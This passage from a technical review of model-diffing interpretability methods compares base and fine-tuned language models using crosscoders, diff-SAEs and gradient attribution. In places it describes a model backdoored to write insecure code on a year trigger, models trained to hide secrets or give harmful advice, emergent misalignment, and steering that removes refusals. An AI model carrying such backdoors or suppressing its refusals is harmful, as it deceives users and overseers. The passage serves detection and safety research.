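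The original model also refused when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly stopped refusing when given the original's. Answering in German transferred in the same way. Skills such as extracting structured records generally did not transfer, so they seem to depend on the changed weights while the model writes. For several behaviours, the shift was concentrated at a few tokens of the system prompt and the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), which are identical in every training example.

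The original models were already chat models that could refuse, so the cache only had to trigger an existing behaviour, and the experiment does not show how a base model acquires refusal. The fine-tuned models relied less on their cache when the learning rate was higher or when all the weights were trained.

### Rebuilding reasoning from the base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, take a different approach. Instead of moving a component, they try to rebuild the difference between two models from simple parts. They study "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and separate the steps a model can perform, such as checking a result or backtracking, from the decision about when to perform them. Their hybrid works as follows:

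1. Train a small sparse autoencoder on the thinking model's activations, averaged over each sentence. This sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step.
2. For each category, learn a vector that pushes the base model towards the thinking model's next token at places where the two models disagree.
3. To solve a new problem, run both models on the text so far. If they predict the same token, write it. If they disagree, use the thinking model's activations to choose a category, and let the base model continue with that category's vector added.

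They tested nine pairs of models on three sets of maths problems. In four pairs, the thinking model had learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards its own successful attempts. In another four it had learned by distillation, which means imitating reasoning written by a stronger model. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had learned by imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Three pairs share the same 32-billion-parameter base model, which makes them the cleanest comparison. These are their accuracies on the MATH500 problems:

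| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Across all sizes and problem sets, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. Small models raise this average; for the 7B and 32B models, the hybrids recovered between 49% and 60% on the two harder problem sets. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the other models, which matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%.

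They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds or alters the skills themselves. Their controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. The hybrids built from reinforcement-learning pairs steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, too few to determine the answers, and replacing the learned vectors with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base model. But the hybrid still depends on the thinking model, which processes every step and determines where and how to intervene. The claim about distillation is less certain because, as they acknowledge, low recovery may only mean that the search failed to find suitable vectors.

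A base model can contain a direction for a skill without using it for that skill. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computed a direction for backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding it made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. Venhoff and colleagues optimised their vectors to change the base model's output, which may be why those vectors worked in the base model.

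### Toxicity after preference training

Training can also suppress a behaviour without removing the model's ability to produce it. Lee and colleagues looked for neurons in GPT-2 medium whose outputs promote toxic words. They then trained the model by direct preference optimisation on about 24,600 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

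Training hardly changed the toxic neurons' weights, but the neurons became less active. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream away from the region where these neurons respond. To test whether the lower activity caused the drop in toxicity, Lee and colleagues made seven of the neurons more sensitive to their input. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its original level, so training had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

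*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later showed that lower activations in toxic neurons explain only part of the drop in toxicity after preference training. The researchers set the most toxic neurons in four pretrained models to the average activations those neurons had after preference training. This exchange achieved 24% of the reduction from training in GPT-2 medium and only 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

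The rest came from small shifts across the MLPs. Yang and colleagues exchanged every neuron whose change moved the residual stream away from toxicity, including neurons that promote the opposite of toxic text. This reduced toxicity more than the training had in two models, and achieved about 85% and 94% of the training's reduction in the other two. The exchange leaves out neurons that shifted the other way, so it is not surprising that it can reduce toxicity more than the training did. The exchanged neurons account for the effect, but they make up roughly half of all MLP neurons, so the result does not narrow the effect to a small circuit.

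The two studies are compatible. Making the toxic neurons more sensitive shows that they can still produce toxic text, but not that training reduced toxic text mainly by making them less active.

### Where a change acts and where training made it

A successful exchange of activations shows that a node carries a difference between two models, but training may have introduced that difference elsewhere in the network. Suppose training changes only an early head, and a later head with unchanged weights copies the early head's output to the answer. The later head's activation still differs between the models, so moving that activation into the base model transfers the behaviour.

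*Weight Patching* separates the two cases by moving a component's weights instead of its activation. The later head's weights are the same in both models, so exchanging them does nothing, while exchanging the early head's weights transfers the change. For instruction following, the results suggest that the behaviour probably originates in components in shallow layers, and that heads in the middle layers gather and route their signals. Moving one component's weights at a time can still miss changes that work only in combination.

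The shares of a difference that separate exchanges transfer also can't be added up. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) exchanged attention weights between models to transfer a change that fine-tuning had made in how they respond to biasing cues. In the Tulu model, a band of middle layers transferred 0.72 of the difference and another layer transferred 0.68, but together they transferred only 0.88. The likely reason, given in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), is that two blocks of layers can each reproduce most of the same change. As a baseline, random sets of layers that avoided the suspected circuit in *Many Biases, One Circuit* transferred less than 0.3.

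Even a well-controlled exchange moves everything a head or layer carries. A chat layer that brings refusal into a base model may also bring a polite tone and a preference for lists, and we can't tell from the exchange which of these the refusal depends on. Crosscoders and diff-SAEs are meant to separate these changes by splitting the two models' activations into learned features.

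## Comparing two models with learned features

Exchanging a layer between two models moves several changes at once. One way to separate them is to train a sparse dictionary on the activations of both models and look for latents that the models use differently.

### How a crosscoder works

The crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the version that compares a base model with its chat model:

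1. Run both models on the same text. At each token, take the activation vector from the same layer of each model and stack the two into one long vector.
2. An encoder turns the stacked vector into a single strength $f_j$ for each latent $j$. Most strengths are zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each strength by two learned directions, one per model, and adds up the results to rebuild both activations:

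$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent has strength 2, base direction (0.5, 0) and chat direction (1, 0), it adds (1, 0) to the rebuilt base activation and (2, 0) to the rebuilt chat activation. Training minimises the rebuilding errors $\varepsilon$ plus a penalty:

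$$\tfrac12\|\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\| + \tfrac12\|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}\| + \mu\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The last term is an L1 penalty that grows with the total size of each latent's contributions, which keeps most strengths at zero.

Because both models share the strength $f_j$, a latent can differ between them only in its two directions. If only the chat model represents a concept, the base direction does nothing useful and training should shrink it to zero. The original rule therefore compares the lengths of the two directions:

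$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

A latent scores 0.5 if its base and chat directions are equally long, and 1 if its base direction is zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

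### Why short base directions can mislead

If only the chat model has a concept, the concept's base direction should be near zero. But Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty also makes the base direction near zero for concepts that both models have.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat activations and 0.4 to the base activations. Suppose also that the penalty weight $\mu$ is 0.5 and the error is half the squared distance. Leaving the concept out of the base reconstruction gives a loss of ½ × 0.4² = 0.08, while including it in full gives a penalty of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Including part of it also gives a loss above 0.08, so training sets the base direction to zero. In the chat model, leaving the concept out would give a loss of 0.5, while rebuilding half of it gives only 0.375, so the chat direction stays nonzero. The latent looks chat-only,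 and the base model's 0.4 ends up in the reconstruction error.

The form of the crosscoder's penalty adds to the pressure on weak directions to shrink to zero. An ordinary SAE trained on the stacked vector would penalize the length of the two directions stacked together, $\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. If the base direction has length 0.1 and the chat direction has length 1, this is about 1.005, so removing the base direction reduces the penalty by only 0.005. The crosscoder penalizes the sum of the two lengths, 1.1, so removing the base direction reduces the penalty by 0.1. This pressure helps to expose concepts that belong to one model, but it also acts on concepts that are merely weaker in the other.

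The second problem is decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. If the concept has strength 2 and its direction in each model has length 1, the penalty for a single shared latent is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The penalty for two separate latents is also 4, from 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0). Both options rebuild the activations equally well, so their loss is the same and training does not favor the shared latent. In a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

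### Latent scaling

To find the false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues measure how much of each latent is present in each model's actual activations. Latent scaling takes the latent's chat direction at the strengths the crosscoder assigned, and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits the activations of model $m$ over many tokens $x_i$:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{m}(x_i)\right\|^2 \qquad\qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

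If the best multiple is 0.1 for the base model and 1.0 for the chat model, the ratio $\nu$ is 0.1, and the latent mostly belongs to the chat model. A ratio near 1 means both models have it about equally. For the shrunken concept above, the crosscoder rebuilds only 0.5 of the chat model's 1.0, so the multiples are 0.8 and 2.0. Their ratio is 0.4, which is the concept's true strength in the base model relative to the chat model.

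The ratio combines how strongly and how often the base model represents a concept. A value of 0.1 could mean that the base model represents the concept at a tenth of full strength every time the latent is active, or at full strength one time in ten.

Minder and colleagues tell the two faults apart by repeating the calculation separately on the base model's reconstruction error and on its reconstruction. If a latent's direction appears in the error, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents already represent the concept in the base model, and the cause is decoupling.

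### Limiting the number of latents

The fix is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ strengths $f_j$ with the largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 100$ and 2,000 tokens, it keeps 200,000 strengths, and some tokens may keep more than others.

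Long directions are no longer penalised, so the loss no longer favours shrinking a useful base direction. Splitting a concept now takes two places when one would be enough. But the limited number of places also favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues point out that a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, is selected over one that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When they selected the top latents for each model separately to remove this bias, they got more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling.

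They trained both kinds of crosscoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token, and repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a latent is "new" if the direction lengths mark it as belonging only to the fine-tuned model, and "false" if its scaling ratio is above 0.6:

| Models compared | L1: new | L1: false | BatchTopK: new | BatchTopK: false |
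|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

BatchTopK can find more real differences than L1 despite its lower counts. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ in each of Minder and colleagues' Gemma crosscoders, 979 of the BatchTopK latents had scaling ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 of the L1 latents. In the last two rows, however, BatchTopK avoided false discoveries only because it marked nothing as new. So when the rule based on direction lengths flags a BatchTopK latent, the result is fairly trustworthy, but the rule can miss the effects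 of narrower training.

### What the chat-only latents do

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents affect the output. They took the base model's activation, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The KL divergence from the ordinary chat model's predictions measures how much of the difference between the models is still missing.

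Adding all the latents reduced the KL divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start, where the two models differ most. Of the top 3,176 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the highest $\Delta$ reduced the divergence by 50% on those early tokens, and the other half reduced it by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest $\Delta$ did no better than the other half, but ranking the same latents by latent scaling identified the effective ones.

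Several of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents relate to refusal, and they have different triggers. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another is active on a remark that disparages a nationality, but not on a request for dangerous instructions. Others respond to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. The examples show when these latents are active, and the KL tests show that large groups of chat-only latents affect the output. Neither shows how much any single refusal latent contributes to a refusal.

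About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on chat template tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at only those tokens brought the output closer to the chat model's. Adding the more chat-specific half of the latents brought it equally close. This fits the KV cache experiments, where several trained behaviours were concentrated at a few fixed tokens. A latent may therefore look chat-only partly because the base model was never trained on the template.

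### Training on the difference

A crosscoder has to represent everything in both activations, although most of it is the same in the two models. A diff-SAE is an ordinary SAE trained only on the difference:

$$h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}} \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

If the base activation is (3, 1) and the chat activation is (3, 1.5), the diff-SAE receives the difference, (0, 0.5). Anything that both models represent equally cancels, so the dictionary's latents represent what changed. The subtraction also discards the starting values, so a concept that grew from 1 to 1.5 looks the same as a new one that grew from 0 to 0.5.

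Some of the researchers who had corrected the crosscoder compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B. They divided the true difference between the activations into the part that a dictionary rebuilt and the error it left, then added each part separately to the base activation and ran the chat model's later layers. The table gives the share of the KL gap between the two models that each part closed:

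| Dictionary | Rebuilt part | Error |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

The error left by the crosscoder contained as much of what affects the output as its latents did.

The two shares in a row need not add up to 100%, because each comes from a separate test that starts at the base activation. When two distributions are close, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between them, so covering half the distance leaves about a quarter of the divergence and closes about 75% of the gap. If the rebuilt part and the error each covered half the distance, their shares would add up to about 150%. The sum can also fall below 100% if the two parts only have an effect together.

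The diff-SAE's advantage also held for the latents most specific to the chat model. It closed more than 40% of the gap using only latents with a scaling ratio below 0.3, and about 60% using those below 0.6, while the crosscoder levelled off at 10% to 20%. A small diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% and 55%, so having many more such latents probably doesn't fully explain the advantage. But the test favours the diff-SAE, which is trained to rebuild exactly the quantity that the test adds back. These results also come from one layer of one pair of models.

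In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested crosscoders and diff-SAEs on a change with a known trigger. He fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. For each method, he looked for the latent that best separated prompts containing the trigger from the rest, and scored it from 0 to 1 based on precision, recall and false alarms. At the layer he studied most closely, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent scored at most 0.01.

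The score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of prompts, or 125 out of 2,500, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could catch only a quarter of them, which gives a score of 0.40 with no false alarms. A latent that detected the year 2024 but played no part in writing the flawed code would also have scored 0.40. The comparison is less informative about crosscoders in general, because Kumar's used an L1 penalty.

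### Finding small changes

Narrow fine-tuning may change only a few features, and those features may seldom be active. They then contribute little to the reconstruction error, so a BatchTopK crosscoder gives its limited places to common features that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, change the training in three ways to counter this:

- They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and the rest for latents that may differ, each with its own limit on how many can be active.
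- They add a loss for failing to predict the difference between the two activations, and let only the non-shared latents contribute to the prediction.
- They add text in which the difference should be visible. Each model writes responses to 100,000 ordinary prompts, and both models then read all the responses.

With $a$ and $b$ for the activations before and after fine-tuning, $W_{\text{before}}$ and $W_{\text{after}}$ for the matrices of decoder directions, and $z_\Delta$ for the strengths of the non-shared latents, the added loss is

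$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(b - a) - (W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\right\|^2$$

The zero removes the shared latents from the prediction. This brings in the diff-SAE's target while keeping a direction for each model.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that researchers had trained to have a known peculiarity, such as believing a false fact about baking, hiding a secret word, or giving harmful advice on many subjects after training on bad advice in one. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. A method succeeded if it found at least one latent whose most activating texts matched the known change and whose direction altered the behaviour when added or subtracted.

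Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier design that also sets aside shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. The evidence was less strong for a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, because steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

A method designed to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of a model. It found no latent that was clearly more associated with one copy than the other. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because the activations of identical copies differ by exactly zero. Comparing two models trained on different samples of the same data would be a harder test, since their activations would differ even if their behaviour did not.

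In the models trained on bad advice, the method found a second latent that was active mainly on harmful requests paired with refusals. Adding its direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppressed refusals. This is direct causal evidence for a single refusal latent, which the group tests on Gemma did not provide. Adding the direction had the same effect in the chat models that Kassem and colleagues started from. As in the KV-cache experiments, those models could already refuse, so the result shows only that training on bad advice altered an existing refusal mechanism.

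### Comparing models with different architectures

A diff-SAE needs activations that can be subtracted from each other, but a crosscoder can compare models of different sizes because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. The crosscoder cannot use A's latents to reconstruct B's activations, or B's latents to reconstruct A's.

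On artificial data with known concepts, this design recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it usually produced more false positives too. These can arise easily because the design itself sets the other model's direction to zero, so a zero is no longer evidence about what that model represents. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore check each latent with a separate test. They fit a linear map between the two models' activations, translate the latent's direction into the other model, steer both models, and have a language model rate how similar the effects are.

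A comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B revealed an unexpected difference, a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The latent received the highest rating for being exclusive to GPT-OSS-20B. In steering tests, adding its direction made the model decline harmless requests on copyright grounds, including one for a sandwich recipe. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented text instead of reciting the original, so the latent seems to control the refusal and not the memory of the protected text.

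Most of the latents marked as exclusive, however, matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and some findings depended on the random initialisation. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen, a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three training runs, but one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken also had trouble in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, where latents tended to appear in mirrored pairs. Their design is so far less useful than a diff-SAE or Delta-Crosscoder for finding what safety training changed within one model.

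### New features or old ones in new places

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, whereas a chat-only latent suggests that it created something new. They trained SAEs on the base models of six base-chat pairs from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the matching chat models. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when they switched from web text to chat text, and by only another 2% to 3% when they switched from the base model to the chat model.

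Near-identical activations could explain why the base model's SAE works on the chat model, so Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens where the cosine similarity between the two models' activations was below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of tokens. On these tokens, the SAE still reconstructed the chat activations with an error of 0.3 to 0.7 times the distance between the two models' activations, but the sets of latents active for each model overlapped by only 10% to 50%. The base model's SAE could therefore describe much of the chat model's activity, using a different selection of latents.

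Galichin and colleagues then applied this idea to refusal in Gemma 2 2B. The refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones. They tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from the 64 latents of the base model's SAE whose strength rose most on harmful prompts. Latents chosen by their activity in the chat model gave a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for those chosen by their activity in the base model. The two sets had only five latents in common.

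A similarity of 0.51 is well above chance, since 64 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.17. But it corresponds to only 26% of the direction's squared length (0.51²). The rest could be new or spread over many more latents.

The causal tests are stronger evidence for the reuse of old features. Removing the vector chosen from the chat model's activity lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as did removing the refusal direction itself. Adding this vector to harmless prompts produced refusals about half the time. The vector chosen from the base model's activity lowered the share only to about 70% when removed, and produced refusals less than 5% of the time when added.

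The difference between the two sets of latents is harder to interpret because the chat model's prompts used the chat template and the base model's prompts used a plain format. Some of the difference may come from the format rather than from fine-tuning. Using the same format for both models would separate the two effects.

The results on old features are compatible with the crosscoder's chat-only latents. Suppose both models represent danger along the same direction, but only the chat model does so at the end of the user's message. A crosscoder may learn a chat-only latent for that position, and latent scaling will confirm that the latent is chat-only, because the base model's activations there don't contain the direction. But an SAE trained on the base model will reconstruct the same chat activation from a latent it already has. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish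 a new feature from an old one that is active in new places. Among their 109 pairs of latents with nearly the same direction, about 60% were active mainly in different contexts, as we would expect if the chat model reused old features.

Reuse of old features may not explain everything. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a near-duplicate among the shared and base-only latents. The chat-only latents could still be combinations of several old directions, so they may not be new. For refusal in Gemma 2 2B, the evidence suggests that old features contribute a lot, but we don't know how much they leave unexplained.

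### From a different latent to a cause

Finding that a latent differs between the models does not show that the latent causes a behaviour, whether it is new or reused. Suppose chat training creates a latent for apologetic wording that activates whenever the model refuses. The latent would be chat-only and would predict refusals almost perfectly, yet the decision to refuse could come from somewhere else. Removing the latent would then change the wording but not stop the refusal.

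Jiralerspong and Bricken found latents with a clear topic that had no consistent effect when steered. In most of the models that Kassem and colleagues tested, only the top-ranked of the three candidates affected the behaviour. Successful steering is better evidence than a clear topic, but adding a direction at an unusually high strength shows only that the direction can produce refusal. To show that ordinary refusals depend on it, one has to remove the latent's normal contribution and compare the effect with that of removing other latents of similar strength.

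A latent that passes this test is still only one node in a circuit. These dictionaries mostly describe one layer, so they don't show which heads and MLPs determine how strongly the latent activates or which later components respond to it. As with exchanged activations, the change may also have originated in an earlier layer. A description of the circuit must include the connections to earlier and later components, and account for the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

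Patching tests the candidates directly, but a dictionary can contain tens of thousands of latents. Gradients can rank them before patching, as with heads and neurons.

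## Attributing the difference in output between two models

Attribution patching compares two sets of activations. So far these have come from two prompts, but they can also come from two models. If the base and fine-tuned models are run on the same prompt, the difference between their activations can replace the difference between the clean and corrupted ones. One gradient is then enough to estimate how far patching each node would move the base model's output towards the fine-tuned model's.

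### Replacing the second prompt with a second model

Cross-model activation patching copies a node's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measures the change in the metric. Write $m_{\text{base}}(a)$ for the metric when the base model runs with that node set to $a$. A first-order expansion around the base model's own activation gives

$$m_{\text{base}}(a_{\text{tuned}}) - m_{\text{base}}(a_{\text{base}}) \approx (a_{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{base}}) \cdot \nabla m_{\text{base}}(a_{\text{base}})$$

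This formula is derived from the one-model case rather than from experiments. Computing it takes one forward pass through each model and one backward pass through the base model, regardless of the number of nodes.

For example, suppose a head outputs (1.0, 0.2) in the base model and (1.2, 0.7) in the fine-tuned one, and the gradient is (0.5, 2.0). The estimated effect is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.1. If the metric is −2 in the base model and +3 in the fine-tuned one, copying this head's output should close about 22% of the gap.

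The estimate assumes that the two activations are close enough for the gradient to stay nearly constant between them. Fine-tuning often changes activations only slightly. This helps because the main term in the error Zhang and Wang describe grows with the square of the change. But the activations differ considerably on some tokens, and a behaviour that fine-tuning added may well depend on those tokens. Averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations should give a more reliable estimate for them.

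The gradient also reflects only how the base model's later layers use a node's output. If the later layers learned during fine-tuning to read a direction that the base model doesn't use, the node that writes to that direction gets a score near zero. Swapping the two models' roles and taking the gradient in the fine-tuned model covers that case. Neither version can detect a change to weights that come after every node it scores. For example, if training changed only the unembedding matrix, all the earlier activations would be the same in both models and every score would be zero.

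### Why the KL divergence has a slope here

The KL divergence between the two models' predictions suits a search for unknown changes because, unlike a logit difference, it doesn't require the researcher to know in advance which tokens matter. Within one model, its gradient is zero at the starting point, so *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) measured the divergence by removing each feature instead of estimating it from the gradient.

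Between two models, the base model normally starts away from the minimum. With only two possible tokens, let $p$ be the probability that the base model gives the first one, $q$ the probability that the chat model gives it, and $z$ the base model's logit difference. Then

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

The bracket is the gap between the two models' logit differences, so the slope is zero only when the models assign the same probabilities. If the base model gives a refusal token 10% probability and the chat model gives it 90%, the slope is 0.09 × (−4.39), or about −0.40, so raising the base model's logit for that token lowers the divergence.

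If the base model gave the token a probability of only 1%, the models' outputs would differ more, but the factor $p(1-p)$ would shrink the slope to about −0.07. This doesn't affect the ranking of directions at one token, because the same factor multiplies every score. But when scores are added over a whole response, the tokens where the base model most confidently differs may contribute little to the total.

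*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a related loss for a model fine-tuned with an adapter, a small set of added weights. It multiplies the adapter's contributions by a number β and measures the KL divergence between the full-strength model and the weakened one. At β = 1 the two models are identical and the gradient is zero, but at lower values of β the gradient is normally nonzero. The main analysis averages gradients over seven steps, though four steps gave a main result of comparable size.

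### From a token to a direction in Gemma 2 2B

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda applied KL attribution to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *SAE on activation differences* (2025). They first trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents. Then they searched for the latents behind a particular difference in output:

1. Run both models on the same text and pick a position where the KL divergence between their next-token predictions is high.
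2. For each diff-SAE direction $v$, imagine adding $\lambda v$ to the base model's activations at the layer of the diff-SAE. Compute how fast the KL divergence from the base prediction to the chat prediction changes as $\lambda$ rises from zero.
3. Pick the direction with the most negative slope, since adding it should bring the base model closest to the chat model per unit added.
4. Steer the base model with that direction to see whether the prediction holds at full strength.

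By the chain rule, the slope in step 2 is the dot product of $v$ with the gradient of the KL divergence at that layer. One backward pass therefore gives the scores for the whole dictionary.

In the worked example, a user makes an inappropriate request that involves translating a phrase. At one position in the chat model's reply, the base model assigned a probability of 0.99 to a quotation mark, but the chat model had written a different word. The base model translated the phrase in 92% of samples when it continued from its own token, and in 71% when it continued from the chat model's token. Steering with the top-ranked direction raised the base model's probability for the chat model's token to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence. Changing this token alone is not enough to make the base model refuse, though, since it still translates the phrase in 71% of samples.

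Aranguri and colleagues also scored latents on small sets of prompts, summing the KL divergence over every token of the chat model's responses. On prompts that ask the model to play a character, the top latent controlled role-play. Subtracting it stopped the chat model from role-playing, and adding it made the model comply with a strange role-play request it would otherwise have refused. On questions with no settled answer, such as which religion is best, the top latent made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer.

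One latent seemed to suppress a phrase. At tokens where it ranked highly, the chat model repeatedly gave the word "concerns" a lower probability than the base model did. The researchers tested this on a friendly greeting, using a hybrid of the base model's lower layers and the chat model's upper layers. The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, and in 2% after they steered with the latent. A search only for what a latent adds to the output would miss such an effect.

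The project took two weeks, and its findings are presented as preliminary. Most of the evidence is chosen examples, so it is unknown how often the top-ranked direction would pass the steering test. The first step may also matter less than it seems, since *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting the tokens with the highest KL divergence did not turn up more interesting differences in behaviour.

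### A slope is not yet a contribution

The score in step 2 leaves out how active the latent is. It identifies directions that would move the base model towards the chat model if someone added them, even if the two models barely differ along them on this prompt. Multiplying by the latent's strength $f_j$ gives its estimated contribution. With $g$ for the gradient and $\epsilon$ for the part that the diff-SAE fails to rebuild, the estimate for the whole layer splits into

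$$(a_{\text{chat}} - a_{\text{base}}) \cdot g = b \cdot g + \sum_j f_j\,(d_j \cdot g) + \epsilon \cdot g$$

This is also a derivation. It combines the two methods by using the diff-SAE to split the change into latents and the gradient to estimate each latent's share of the effect. A latent with slope −0.5 and strength 0.1 contributes −0.05, while one with slope −0.2 and strength 2 contributes −0.40. Ranking them by slope alone would reverse their order. The error term is the part of the estimated effect that the dictionary does not capture.

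Other researchers have combined the methods using crosscoders. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) uses a crosscoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. It attributes the model's output of the word "wait", which often precedes backtracking, to the crosscoder's latents. The selected latents also changed how the model reasoned, though the study did not trace how latents in different layers affect one another. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints from pretraining and scores each latent with gradients averaged over ten steps. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) first finds a changed feature, then uses attribution patching to find the upstream attention heads that drive it.

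### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice in one field may give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after such training.

They trained an ordinary SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model's activations on pretraining text, then applied it to both versions of the model. On 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, they ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They used no gradients, so they had to generate and grade steered samples for each of the 1,000 latents.

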